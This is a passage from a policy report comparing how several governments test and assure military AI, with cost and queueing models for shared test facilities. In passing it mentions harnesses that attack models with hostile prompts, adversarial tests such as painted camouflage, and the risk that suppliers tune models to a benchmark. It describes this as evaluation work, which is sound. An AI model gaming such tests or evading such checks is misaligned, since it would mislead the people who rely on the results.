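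The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of GAO's review, reports that during this gap officials from four organisations ran into problems that a meeting might have helped with. GAO recommended a clear charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both.

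### Britain

Britain has no equivalent of DOT&E, whose duties are set by statute and which reports to the legislature every year. Its main rule for military AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. A Joint Service Publication is internal policy rather than law. The directive part binds the ministry's staff and applies to suppliers through their contracts.

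JSP 936 covers the whole life of an AI system, from planning and data through testing to use. The ministry's main organisations must each name a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks and refer the larger ones to more senior people for approval. The rules apply to payroll tools as well as weapons, with no equivalent of the 500-user threshold in Section 1533. Their weakness is that the project team, which wants the system to succeed, is also responsible for much of the evidence about it.

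The second British document, Future Advantage Through Evaluation, covers testing in general. In the 30 January 2026 version, the UK Ministry of Defence warns that satellites now observe its trials, that specialists are scarce in some fields and that organisations do not share their test data. It wants testing on ranges, in simulation and during exercises and operations to inform decisions throughout a system's life. It also plans to help regulators handle digital evidence, and to consult on how to organise testing across defence. The ministry published these intentions as non-binding guidance.

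Private companies do some of the work under long contracts. QinetiQ provides the ministry's range services, and Thales measures radar signatures. The ministry's head office, research laboratory and procurement organisation jointly run a programme to modernise the rest.

The policy would also change the role of testers. It describes "a shift from testing performance to coaching it", and suggests that systems increasingly do not need to pass a separate test. Coaching should catch faults while they are cheap to fix, which is also why GAO wants testers involved early. But someone who has spent two years improving a system is badly placed to judge whether it is good enough. The American division between developmental and operational testing deals with this problem, at least for major weapons. If Britain drops the separate test, it will need another way to bring in a tester who did not help to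 build the system.

### NATO, the European Union, India and Japan

NATO leaves weapons testing to its members, and its standards bind only those that adopt them. Its 2021 AI strategy set out six principles of responsible use, including reliability and traceability, and in 2022 the alliance created a Data and AI Review Board to put them into practice. A revised strategy in July 2024 called for an alliance-wide testing network that would use existing test centres.

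The European Defence Agency, which helps EU governments cooperate on military research and purchasing, can bring national testers together but cannot certify or ban a weapon. In 2025 it published a white paper called *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*. The EU's AI Act is binding but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

India published its Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework in October 2024. It calls for developers and evaluators to examine reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. It consists of principles and guidelines for the armed forces and is not legally binding.

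Japan's June 2025 guidelines are more procedural. The defence ministry first sorts AI-equipped weapons under development by how far the AI influences their destructive power. High-risk projects then go through a legal and policy review, and a technical review of matters such as human control and the risk of malfunction. The ministry will not allow development of lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement. These reviews happen early, while designs are still easy to change, but they cannot replace tests of the finished system.

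| | Who tests | Is testing binding? | Are results public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Contractors and the services, with DOT&E overseeing major programmes | By statute for major weapons, mostly by internal policy for other AI | Partly, in DOT&E's annual report |
| Britain | Project teams, suppliers and government scientists | By internal policy | Not routinely |
| NATO | Mainly its members | Only where members adopt a standard | Not routinely |
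| European Defence Agency | EU member states | No | Not routinely |
| India | Developers and evaluators in defence organisations | No, the framework is guidance | Not routinely |
| Japan | The defence ministry reviews projects during development | By ministry guidelines, not statute | Not routinely |

Of the six countries, the United States still has the strongest legal protection for independent testing and the most public reporting, even after the cuts. Outside observers know about the shortages at DOT&E because American auditors publish their findings, and a comparable shortage in another country might go unreported.

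### Is slow approval itself a danger?

The Pentagon's case for speed starts from the fair point that delay also harms troops. As GAO points out, they rely on older and less capable equipment for every month that a programme runs late. The January strategy goes further and treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully follow its users' intentions. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth describes barriers such as testing and contracting as operational risks.

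A simple calculation shows when this is right. Let *L* be the loss from going without the system for a month, and *d* the months that a test takes. Let *q* be the chance that the system has a serious fault, *h* the chance that the test finds it, and *C* what the fault would cost in service. If finding the fault avoids that cost, testing first is better when

*qhC* > *Ld*.

Suppose an air base at war loses two aircraft a month that the drone-warning system would have saved. A month of testing would find four out of five serious faults, and a serious fault left in the system would lead to the loss of 40 aircraft. If there is a 10% chance of such a fault, testing saves 3.2 aircraft on average, more than the two lost during the delay, so the base should test first. If the chance is 5%, testing saves only 1.6, and the base should switch the system on now.

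In peacetime the base loses no aircraft to drones, so almost any test is worth a month's delay. The strategy tells officials to approach such trade-offs "as if we were at war", which means using the wartime value of *L* even in peacetime. Its defenders can reply that a peacetime delay may mean starting the next war with an older system and less practice in using it. That is a good argument for putting AI in exercises early, but a weaker one for relying on untested AI in the field. The harm from a fault also grows with the number of units using the same model, which is very large under a policy of giving new models to the whole force.

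Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, accept much of the case for speed and think many of the barriers the Pentagon removed should have gone long ago. But they say it has not built the capacity to evaluate the systems it now lets through. In May 2026 the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most secret networks to eight, without matching growth in evaluation staff or infrastructure. During the war with Iran, American forces used an AI system to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

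Kane and Chaudhry also argue that hurried evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and then work around it. This is plausible, but they also warn that fluent answers with precise coordinates invite too much trust. Operators could err in either direction, so somebody has to measure how they use the model.

Some of their evidence is weaker. The hallucination rates they cite, from 27% to 85% on short factual questions, come from a benchmark published in April 2025, several generations of models ago. They write that the June memorandum mandated deployment within a month, but that target is in the January strategy, and the memorandum calls for new models "without delay". They also write that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance, but it assigns named officials to write test methods and an assurance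 strategy. It provides no money for this work, however, and they are right in the narrower sense that nobody has the job of checking that each system passes.

The strategy's leading projects were due to give their first demonstrations by July 2026. Kane and Chaudhry say the department missed that deadline and has made no statement about the projects' status. If so, a board with power to waive test rules was not enough to keep the projects on schedule, and testing may not have been the main obstacle.

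*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, helps to explain why. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed American and Ukrainian specialists and examined eight bottlenecks, using autonomous drones as a case study. Some of the problems he describes are unrelated to testing. Mass-producing drones would require non-Chinese parts that do not exist yet, and using them well would require new doctrine, training and supply chains. He expects a war with a major power to remove most barriers, but not the technical and industrial ones, and by then it may be too late to start work on those.

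Steckler notes that software-only tools are simpler to build and scale than drones, so testing could well account for a larger share of the delay for a language model. He concludes that the Pentagon should modernise testing and oversight rather than eliminate them, partly because how widely troops use AI will depend on trust. His study relies on interviews and covers only one technology, so it cannot show how many months testing adds. Neither the Pentagon nor its critics give that figure, although it would settle much of the argument.

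A month is long enough for some tests. Automated benchmarks on a new language model may take only days, and testers can quickly compare it with the old one on stored inputs. An uplift study with 40 trained operators would be hard to finish in that time, and no 30-day test can show how an agent's memory will affect it after 90 days. The strategy's target doesn't distinguish between uses, but it would make sense to release a new model for office work within 30 days and keep it away from targeting until the slower tests are done.

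### What a test regime needs

Testers must be able to report bad results without permission from the people those results embarrass. DOT&E has that independence for major weapons. For other AI, Section 1533 gives the lead to the head of CDAO, whose office must report monthly on how fast its projects deploy. The section also directs the Secretary to consider an organisation's "equities", meaning its stake in a field, when choosing who leads on AI there. People with a stake often know the work best, so they can reasonably help write the tests, but someone else should decide whether a system has passed.

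Testers also need access to the model and its data, which the buyer should secure before signing the contract. In the survey for the October 2026 review, an Air Force respondent said that suppliers' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms, according to Bot Mutiny. A Marine Corps respondent said that the Pentagon's responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, where many of the riskier uses are likely to be. Another GAO audit found that the Pentagon did not require its staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, including lessons on contract terms for data rights and testing. Each new contract team may therefore have to work out for itself what to ask for. At a minimum, it should ask for notice of every change to the model and for the right to run, on government machines, the exact version that troops will use.

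Skilled staff are the hardest resource to add quickly. GAO has also found that the Pentagon had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce, and it is difficult to recruit without measuring the shortage. The June memorandum directs agencies to use special pay and hiring powers and to start building a reserve of outside AI experts. A reserve could help with a sudden rush of new models, but it would need rules on conflicts of interest because many of the people who best understand a supplier's model work for that supplier or a rival.

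Finally, a bad test result needs to have consequences. DOT&E can hold up a major programme by refusing to approve its test plan, but nobody has a comparable power over a language model that the Pentagon wants to deploy within 30 days. Testers with an outright veto, though, would tend to keep asking for more tests, because they would be blamed if a system failed but not if it arrived late.

A better rule would let testers stop a system by default and let a named senior official overrule them for a limited time. The June memorandum already contains such a rule for suppliers it would otherwise exclude. An agency can keep one of these suppliers by granting an exception for at most one year, but the head of the agency must personally report the exception in writing to two White House officials within 30 days. The Barrier Removal Board could adopt the same procedure for every test it waives.

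## Which national testing and simulation facilities exist?

Independent testers also need test facilities. Physical ranges and laboratories let them test real equipment as it flies, transmits or fires. A simulation network links simulators at different sites in one shared scenario. A software platform runs AI models on stored data and scores them, and may need little more than a server room. Testers of the drone-warning system could use a platform to compare models that tell drones from birds, a network to rehearse a raid on several bases at once, and a range to see how the system responds to real starlings.

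### Ranges and live trials

Ranges are the oldest of these facilities. The US Air Force Test Center operates at Arnold, Eglin and Edwards air force bases, and Eglin is responsible for weapons, navigation and command-and-control systems, among other things. At Edwards, one test wing has about 90 aircraft and flies more than 1,900 test missions a year, according to 2021 figures in the National Academies study. The imaginary ministry would need nearly nine times as many live flights (16,800 a year), even with a good simulator. Many of these would use small drones, which are easier to launch than jets, but the total would still be large for any air force.

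DOT&E believes the United States needs more open-air range space and better connections between its ranges. It has found that existing laboratories and ranges do not represent current or future enemy forces well enough. The F-35's testers, for example, had to use a simulator because no range had enough enemy weapons, though DOT&E depends on ranges and so has a reason to ask for more of them. DOT&E has also listed AI among the technologies that testers could evaluate better on ranges with more capacity and advanced data collection.

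The UK Ministry of Defence describes British ranges as often isolated, both geographically and digitally, and not equipped to record and easily share the data needed to check simulations, which is a particular problem for AI. Thirty matched flights can provide as much evidence as 150 live trials, but only if the range records each flight path and the weather well enough for testers to repeat the flight in simulation. Project Zeus addresses this at one site, using a digital copy of Radnor Range. The ministry also plans to improve the ranges' connections and to develop test equipment that can travel with units on exercise.

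Some of Britain's largest AI trials have been temporary events. In 2023, Dstl ran a five-day exercise in the Solent, the strait between the Isle of Wight and the English mainland, to help AI identify small boats and the people in them. The Royal Navy (2023) reports that it involved 13 vessels, about 130 people, several drones, a light aircraft and more than 50 cameras and sensors spread over 18 miles. The UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air* describes a later trial that combined land, sea and air equipment to provide data for developing and validating AI.

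In the Solent, fifty cameras filmed the same 13 boats over five days in the same week's weather. Mistakes would cluster by boat and by day, so the footage provides far fewer independent trials than frames. The data could still serve as a test set for years if the ministry keeps some of it from suppliers. Once suppliers have trained on all of it, further testing will require hiring the boats again to collect new data.

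### Simulation networks

The Defence Simulation Network carries simulation traffic between British government bodies and allied countries, without putting live operational networks at risk. (Its other name is the Joint and Multi-National Interoperability Assurance Network.) It does not test anything itself. Suppose that an autonomous boat's software runs in a simulator at one site while a helicopter crew flies a simulator at another. The network tells each where the other is. If the message takes a fifth of a second and the helicopter is flying at 70 metres per second, the boat's software sees it

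70 × 0.2 = 14 metres

behind its true position. That hardly matters for a test of search patterns, but could spoil a test of collision avoidance. Testers therefore have to validate the connection for each use, along with the simulators at either end.

The ministry says it will consider the growing needs of testers when it next upgrades the network. Defence Digital, the ministry's IT organisation, was still developing the Defence Synthetic Environment Programme in January 2026. The programme is meant to let people across the ministry find, combine and run models for testing and other purposes. The Defence Simulation Centre also keeps a catalogue of shared simulation resources.

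The ministry acknowledges that simulation is widespread in British defence but well integrated across it only for training, and these programmes respond to that weakness. A catalogue makes it easier to reuse a good terrain model, but also easier to combine models that were not designed to work together. We found no public account of an AI test in the Synthetic Environment Programme, which is unsurprising because the programme is still under development.

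In a smaller British test, the developers of ARCIMS, an uncrewed vessel, ran its navigation software through difficult simulated encounters that required legally and operationally sound decisions. The Naval Authority and Technology Group, a ministry body that is helping to set standards for uncrewed systems, oversaw the exercise. UK Defence Journal quotes the developer's principal software engineer as saying that the vessel made safe and sometimes clever decisions, followed the international collision rules and kept a safe distance from other vessels. Outside oversight makes this more than a company demonstration, but readers would need the number of encounters and near misses, not just the developer's praise, to judge how strong the evidence is.

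### Britain's AI Model Arena

In November 2025, the ministry's Defence AI Centre announced the AI Model Arena, a software platform for comparing suppliers' models. Advai, a British company that tests AI, is building it in partnership with the centre and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena*. It is meant to assess up to 100 models at once, in four categories. For the launcher detector, they might cover questions like these:

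| Category | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Performance | How many launchers does it find in ordinary images, and how many false alarms does it raise? |
| Reliability | Does it do equally well across ordinary images of the same kind? |
| Robustness | What happens in snow, or when part of the image is missing? |
| Security | Can an enemy hide a launcher with a painted pattern? |

*The AI Model Arena* (Fawcett, 2025), written on behalf of Advai, describes a fairly simple procedure. Advai and its customer choose a military need, such as detecting objects or retrieving information, and design tests for it. Suppliers submit trained models through a common interface, every model takes identical tests, and a secure dashboard ranks the results. Fawcett lists three of the ministry's four key categories, defining them as consistent behaviour under normal, extreme and hostile conditions, but omits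 performance. Performance is essential because a detector that missed every launcher would still behave consistently.

The Arena's identical tests and common scoring rule make it a benchmark, however realistic the tests are. Fawcett disagrees because the Arena uses realistic, changing scenarios instead of narrow, fixed data. The identical tests and common scoring rule are also the Arena's main advantage over letting suppliers test themselves.

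Suppose one model is right in 82% of cases and another in 80%. If each supplier tests its model on separate cases, each needs about 2,950 of them before a two-point gap is distinguishable from chance at the usual 95% level. In the Arena, both models see the same cases, and many of those will be easy for both or hard for both. If *D* is the share of cases in which exactly one model is right and *g* is the gap between their scores, the number of shared cases needed is

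*n* = 1.96² × (*D* − *g*²) ÷ *g*².

With *D* at 6% and *g* at 2%, that comes to about 570 cases, so the ministry can compare two suppliers with about a fifth as many cases. This greatly reduces the work if an expert has to label each one.

When 100 models are compared at once, the top score will be partly luck, as it is with repeated submissions. The ministry plans to narrow the field in phases, which will deal with this problem if each phase uses new cases. The ministry will also give suppliers feedback to help them improve their models. This is useful for a small company with a promising product, but it can also help a supplier tune its model to the test.

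DSEI Gateway's *UK to launch AI Model Arena to support suppliers* (2025) cites a ministry spokesperson as saying that every supplier gets the same problem and criteria, with automatic scoring. The article says that testing will use either open-source data or the ministry's own. The ministry's data would be the better test, since suppliers may already have trained on the open data.

The ministry intends to pass models that do well in the Arena on to its procurement teams and innovation schemes, and to test them more fully before deployment. Still, it says that the Arena will eventually give the same insight as more intensive reviews, in much less time. Advai claims that the Arena can evaluate up to 20 times as many models as a traditional pilot, in half the time and for less money. Neither appears to have published a comparison that would let anyone check these claims. One such comparison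 would put the same ten models through both the Arena and full reviews, to see whether the results lead to the same buying decisions.

The Arena builds on an earlier comparison for the Royal Navy, which Advai carried out with the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE), a Home Office unit that works on public-sector data problems. The ministry calls the comparison its first independent side-by-side test of AI models from several suppliers, but does not give the number of models, the task or the scores. ACE's *Proving the value of the Royal Navy’s AI roadmap* describes a different project, which explored how AI might predict maintenance needs and help against drones, so it does not supply the missing scores.

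The Defence AI Centre aimed to have the Arena live by its conference in March 2026. Nine months later, there is no clear public sign of whether it opened on time, whether the pilot has finished or what the pilot found, though a little-noticed parliamentary reply or company post may contain the answer. The Arena may be working well, but its rankings sit on a secure dashboard. So far, outsiders have descriptions of the platform from the ministry and Advai but no evidence of how it performs.

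The civil side of the British government has been more open about a different trial, in which teams used frontier models to look for weaknesses in government software. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab*, published in June 2026, reports that the models did best when given narrow tasks inside a structured process. The teams concluded that this structure mattered more than the choice of model. If the same is true of military staff work, a platform that only ranks models will leave out the more important part of the system.

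### The Pentagon's harnesses

The Pentagon has been trying to build shared test tools for AI since at least 2021. In February of that year, its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which later became part of CDAO, sought companies to supply testing services to the department and "the entire U.S. government", as Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported. The ceiling on orders was more than $249 million, but this does not show how much testing the government bought.

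By August 2022, CDAO had several software tools under a programme called the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). Its head of testing, Elliott (2022), in *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, presented four of them:

| Tool | Who developed it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Themis | MORSE Corp, for CDAO | Tests models that find objects in video or divide images into regions. Suppliers can submit models through a standard interface. |
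| VORTEX | Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory | Evaluates models on streaming video. Several Pentagon programmes had used it. |
| Armory | A DARPA programme, with collaborators including IBM, MITRE and Google Research | Measures resistance to attacks on models that handle images, video or sound. |
| XAI Toolkit | A DARPA programme, with universities and companies | Shows which parts of an input influenced a model's answer. |

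So the Pentagon already had a working harness that accepted models from different suppliers, but it was for vision models. Elliott's timetable scheduled "scaling" such work to the whole department for 2024, two years later. In February of that year, CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) still listed the difficulty of scaling tools across the Pentagon's networks, platforms and missions as a main problem, along with testers' lack of expertise and the shortage of tools for realistic conditions. JATIC covered only the testing of models, starting with image classification and object detection. CDAO chose this focus because such tools suit many missions and because testers need to understand the model before they test the system around it. Starting with the model is sensible, but it leaves out the operator, the network and the mission.

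MYSTIC DEPOT, the harness for any supplier's AI mentioned earlier, is a much broader attempt. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for it in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* lists the main parts, which would work roughly in this order:

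1. An interface connects the harness to the supplier's model.
2. An execution engine runs the tasks.
3. A measurement system scores the results.
4. A reporting layer presents them to the people who have to decide.
5. A monitoring system brings in new models and tests them automatically as they appear.

The harness has to run on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on computers with no outside connection. It also has to attack models automatically with hostile prompts. The government wants to use it for several programmes, so a supplier might eventually face one test procedure instead of one for each customer.

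The solicitation also calls for benchmarks, because the harness would be of little use without good tests. It seeks a method for determining what a mission requires, breaking this into small measurable tasks, writing the inputs and scoring rules, setting a baseline, and keeping the benchmark current and hard to game. In other words, the government wants to define the criteria but needs industry's help to work out how. Peck, writing in Military Times, adds that the benchmarks must establish what counts as a good score. This is the hardest part, because the answer depends on how serious a mistake would be in each mission.

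The most distinctively military requirement concerns bad communications. The harness must simulate networks that are denied, degraded, intermittent or limited, in a way that testers can reproduce. Reproducibility matters because each model has to suffer the same interruptions at the same moments, or one may simply have had an easier afternoon. Suppose a large model on a distant server completes 90% of staff tasks over a good link and 50% over a bad one, while a small model on the unit's own computer completes 75% either way. If *b* is the share of tasks that arrive while the link is bad, the large model is better as long as

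90(1 − *b*) + 50*b* > 75,

which means that *b* must stay below 37.5%. An ordinary benchmark would always choose the large model. DIU insists that the harness must not favour particular designs or suppliers, but this can only mean that the tests must be the same for everyone. A test of bad links ought to favour a model that can do without them.

DIU also wants testers to compare people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. The uplift study described earlier did not test the AI alone, and including that test can change the conclusion. Suppose operators alone are right 85% of the time, and the AI alone 95%. If the operators accept most of the AI's errors and reject some of its good advice, the two together might reach only 92.7%, as in the earlier example. A study that compared only operators with and without the AI would show an uplift of nearly eight points, but not that the operators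 were making the software's results worse. There may still be good legal and moral reasons to keep the operators, but the full comparison would show the commander that they needed better training or a better screen.

Companies had until 24 March to respond. DIU does not appear to have announced a contract since then, although an award may have gone unreported. No results are public, as would be expected if the harness has not been built. The FAS memo had proposed a central benchmarking hub led jointly by CDAO and DIU. MYSTIC DEPOT could supply much of the software for such a hub, but someone would still have to decide who writes the tests and who must act on the scores. The AI test range in the June memorandum is a separate plan.

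### A civilian platform that plans to publish

NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE) in July 2026. Like the Arena, AITE tests every model with the same hidden data, metrics and scoring, but it accepts tests as well as models from outside. A data provider contributes unreleased data and a useful task, and learns how leading models perform on it. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others. NIST acts as a neutral host, which keeps the test data out of training sets.

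Anyone who accepts the rules can ask to take part, according to NIST's road map for the programme (2026). The first three tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, and use models that handle both images and text, as NIST explained in its launch notice. The programme started with results from one model. NIST plans to accept very few more tests and models at first, then expand over three more phases towards hundreds of tests. It has set no dates because the pace depends on its capacity and on how many people want to take part.

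The most useful feature for defence may be the leaderboard NIST has promised to publish, which will list each eligible model, its dataset, task and metric, and its scores with their uncertainty. These details let readers judge whether the gap between first and second place is meaningful. Participation is voluntary, so a supplier with a weak model can stay away, but a ministry buying weapons can make the test a condition of the contract.

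AITE will not test most military systems. NIST wants it to handle controlled but unclassified information eventually, but that would exclude secret sensor data. A ministry could copy the arrangement on a secure network, where an intelligence agency could contribute images that suppliers never see and a separate test organisation could run the suppliers' models on them.

NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which runs automated tests of models' skill in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), CAISI coordinates government assessments of what models can do in cyber, chemical and biological work with both peaceful and harmful uses. These assessments help officials judge what an attacker might do with a model, but commanders want to know whether it will work for their own staff.

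### Facilities in other countries

Australia and Canada have set up defence AI centres, but these are not necessarily testing facilities. Australia's opened in July 2024 to coordinate and speed up the adoption of AI. It has a central hub, with development spread across the organisation, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Supporting decision advantage with the Defence AI Centre*. Canada's is part of the Department of National Defence's Digital Services Group, according to the department's *Enabling the Defence Team for an AI-driven future* (2026). Either centre could commission tests or share the results of tests run by others. NATO's planned testing network would rely on members' existing centres. France, India, South Korea and Singapore may be further ahead than Australia, Canada or NATO.

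### Announced, working and independently assessed

As of December 2026, the table shows separately whether each facility is working and whether anyone outside it has checked that its results are sound. For entries marked "None found", classified or little-noticed results may still exist.

| Facility | Who may use it | Status | Outside assessment | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force test ranges | Mainly Air Force programmes | Working | DOT&E finds American ranges short of space and realistic threats | Occasional, by programme |
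| F-35 simulator | F-35 testers and pilots | Working | DOT&E judged it adequate for the test, with limitations | Mission counts, but the main report is classified |
| Defence Simulation Network | British government bodies and allies | Working | None found | None found for AI |
| Defence Synthetic Environment Programme | Ministry of Defence staff | In development in January 2026 | None found | None found |
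| AI Model Arena | Suppliers with models for the ministry's problems | Announced, opening unconfirmed | None found | None found |
| JATIC tools | Pentagon testers, and suppliers in the case of Themis | Several working by 2022 | None found | Some of the software, but no model scores found |
| MYSTIC DEPOT | Several US government programmes | Sought, with no award found | None found | None found |
| NIST's AITE | Anyone who accepts the rules | Working, in its first phase | None found | Launched with results from one model |

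Only the ranges and the F-35 simulator have outside assessments in the table, and they are also the facilities least designed for AI. DOT&E could assess the simulator because there was flight data to compare it with. A software platform needs a similar check of whether the models it ranks highly also perform well in live trials.

That check can easily go wrong if it follows only the models the platform selects. Suppose 100 suppliers each submit a model to a platform like the Arena, and 20 of the models would do the job. The platform sends ten forward, and seven of them succeed in live trials. The success rate is 70%, but it doesn't account for the 13 good models among the 90 rejects. To find out about those, testers would have to trial some of the rejects. Thirty chosen at random would include about four good ones on average, enough for the ministry to suspect that its platform was rejecting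 more good models than it let through.

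## Would a national facility let assurance scale?

Most existing facilities serve one armed service, one programme or one kind of model. A national facility would give every programme in a ministry the same simulators, threat models, hidden test data and specialist staff. The case for it has five premises:

1. It costs a great deal to build a test environment and show that it matches reality.
2. Many systems can share one environment.
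3. Systems tested in the same environment produce comparable results.
4. Secret data about enemy weapons can stay in one place.
5. Small suppliers gain access to tests they could not afford to build.

If these hold, a ministry gets more assurance for its money from one shared facility than from twenty separate ones.

### Who makes the case

The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, supports the premise about cost. It lists upfront investment among the challenges of digital engineering, which uses computer models throughout a system's life.

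CNAS wants testers and contractors to share validated simulation tools instead of each building their own. A second CNAS study (2025) recommends common tools for a different reason, to help autonomous systems work together. CNAS's donors include defence contractors, and contractors would receive the tools.

The FAS memo proposes a central repository of benchmarks under CDAO, so that testers could compare a model's results across versions. It would also have Pentagon staff test the models by attacking them, because they know classified threats that outside companies cannot fully reproduce. The memo asks for $10 million on top of an existing $10 million budget, partly because benchmarking an advanced model can cost millions. Its example of an advanced model is GPT-3, which dates from 2020, so the estimate needs redoing. The writer held a six-month fellowship for promoting AI safety policies,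 so the memo is advocacy, though the writer apparently had no commercial stake.

*The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article published by the British trade body techUK, argues that the government should fund assurance as critical national infrastructure, because a country that cannot test a model has to rely on the supplier's claims about it. Some of techUK's members could sell that assurance. The article's main example is a dispute in February 2026, when the US military faced losing an Anthropic model that it used across its operations. Independent tests could have shown how reliable the model was, but they would not have supplied a replacement or settled how reliable a model must be before it controls a weapon.

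Governments themselves make the argument about small suppliers. The US Army opened its test ranges to private companies in August 2026 to speed up work on drones and cheap interceptors (Sampson, 2026, *Army opens test ranges to private industry*). In Britain, Defence Online reports that the Ministry of Defence changed its contract with QinetiQ in October 2025 to reduce the cost and complexity that had kept small firms off its ranges.

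The three proposals, from CNAS, FAS and techUK, call for shared tools, shared benchmarks and public money. None requires them to be in one building, so a ministry could spread them over many sites.

### When sharing is cheaper

Let *F* be the cost of an environment for one programme, *v* the cost of running one system's tests, and *G* the cost of building a shared facility. For *k* systems, separate testing costs

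*k*(*F* + *v*)

and shared testing costs

*G* + *kv*.

The running costs are the same either way, so sharing is cheaper when *G* < *kF*.

With invented prices of £8 million for *F*, £1 million for *v* and £100 million for *G*, shared testing is cheaper than separate testing for 13 or more systems. For the imaginary ministry's 40 high-risk systems, separate testing would cost £360 million and shared testing £140 million.

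This assumes that a new system can simply plug in. In practice, engineers may have to connect its software, model its sensors and validate the result. If that costs *a* per system, sharing is cheaper only when

*G* < *k*(*F* − *a*).

| Cost of adapting the facility to each system | Sharing is cheaper from | Shared cost for 40 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 systems | £140 million |
| £3 million | 21 systems | £260 million |
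| £6 million | 51 systems | £380 million |

In the last row, testing 40 systems costs £20 million more in the shared facility than separately. Adaptation costs little for image detectors, which all receive images and mark the objects in them. It would cost much more for a submarine, a drone and a planning agent, which operate in almost entirely different environments.

The Joint Simulation Environment, where pilots flew the F-35's simulated test missions, shows that sharing a simulator is possible but takes work. Heckmann (2025) reports in *Air Force, Navy Aircraft Simulator Facility Stretching Its Wings* that smaller versions aboard aircraft carriers also simulate three other types of aircraft. Navy teams have also flown uncrewed combat aircraft in the simulator alongside F-35 pilots, according to NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics*. But an Air Force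 colonel told a conference that the original design served one purpose in one place, and that engineers had spent several years reworking it for wider use.

Real prices are hard to find. MAG Aerospace, a defence contractor, puts the simulator's fiscal 2026 budget request at $46.5 million, for hardware and training equipment. Britain is spending £10.5 million on a civilian Centre for AI Measurement. Neither figure is the full price of a national facility, and there is no comparable figure for what separate programmes would spend.

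The model also assumes that every programme would otherwise build its own environment. Many small programmes would go without one, so a national facility would save the ministry less money than the formula gives. But it would also make possible tests that nobody would otherwise have run, which may well be the better reason to build it.

### Waiting for a slot

Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, list the main risk of public test laboratories as becoming a bottleneck. A simple queue shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a facility has one test station, systems arrive at random, and tests take a week on average, with many short ones and a few very long ones. If the station is busy for a share *u* of the time, the average time from arrival to result is

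1 ÷ (1 − *u*) weeks.

Delays grow because the station cannot save an idle week for later, so a quiet month does nothing to shorten the queue in a busy one. The Pentagon wants new models in users' hands within 30 days of release, which is a useful limit to compare:

| Share of time the station is busy | Average weeks, including waiting | Tests that take more than 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 5% |
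| 50% | 2 | 12% |
| 75% | 4 | 34% |
| 90% | 10 | 65% |

To finish 95% of tests within 30 days, the station would have to stand idle 70% of the time. An auditor might call that spare capacity waste, and a finance ministry would be tempted to cut it. Britain allows more than 30 days. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) describes a three-month lane for buying software and AI, open since April 2026. A ten-week test would leave three weeks for the rest of the purchase.

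The remedy is to add stations that share one queue. With five stations, each busy 90% of the time, the average time falls from ten weeks to about two and a half, and the share of tests that take more than 30 days falls from 65% to 17%. Five facilities with the same workload but separate queues would still take ten weeks on average, because one could stand idle while another had a backlog. The bottleneck is therefore more a reason to avoid a small facility than a shared one. A network of sites would get the benefit of pooling only if a system can be tested at whichever site is free.

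Making test lengths more uniform also reduces delays. If every test took exactly one week, the average time to get through the single station at 90% use, including the wait, would be 5.5 weeks instead of ten. A facility could offer standard one-week slots and send unusually long tests elsewhere.

In December 2024, Derek Greer, the head of the Joint Simulation Environment, said staff were turning users away because the schedule was full. He planned to expand from one site to five within about a year. NAVAIR has since described three of the new sites as under development. Much of the demand came from pilots who wanted to train, so testers of a new system had to compete with squadrons preparing to deploy. A facility built for AI would need to reserve time for tests, or training could crowd them out.

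Queues matter much less for tests run in software. If 50 suppliers submit image detectors on the same day, a ministry can run 50 copies of the evaluation harness, if it has enough computers. The scarce resources are cockpits, ranges, trained operators and experts who can score a plan. If each of the imaginary ministry's 1,600 updates a year needed a week at a physical test station, the ministry would need at least 31 stations working all year. It therefore makes sense to keep those stations for tests that software cannot do.

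### When the shared simulator is wrong

Twenty programmes with separate simulators will probably make some mistakes, but not all the same one. If each simulator has a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw, two programmes on average will get misleading results. If all twenty share one simulator with the same chance of a flaw, the average is still two, but there is a 10% chance that all twenty are misled at once. That is much worse for a commander, whose drones, sensors and planning tools could all fail in the same battle.

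A shared simulator also gives each programme a chance to catch errors that affect the others. If live flights for one drone show that the simulated fog is too thin, engineers can correct it for every programme. Suppose this extra scrutiny cuts the chance of a lasting flaw from 10% to 4%. The average number of misled programmes then falls from two to 0.8, but there is still a 4% chance that all twenty are misled, and live trials are the main protection against that.

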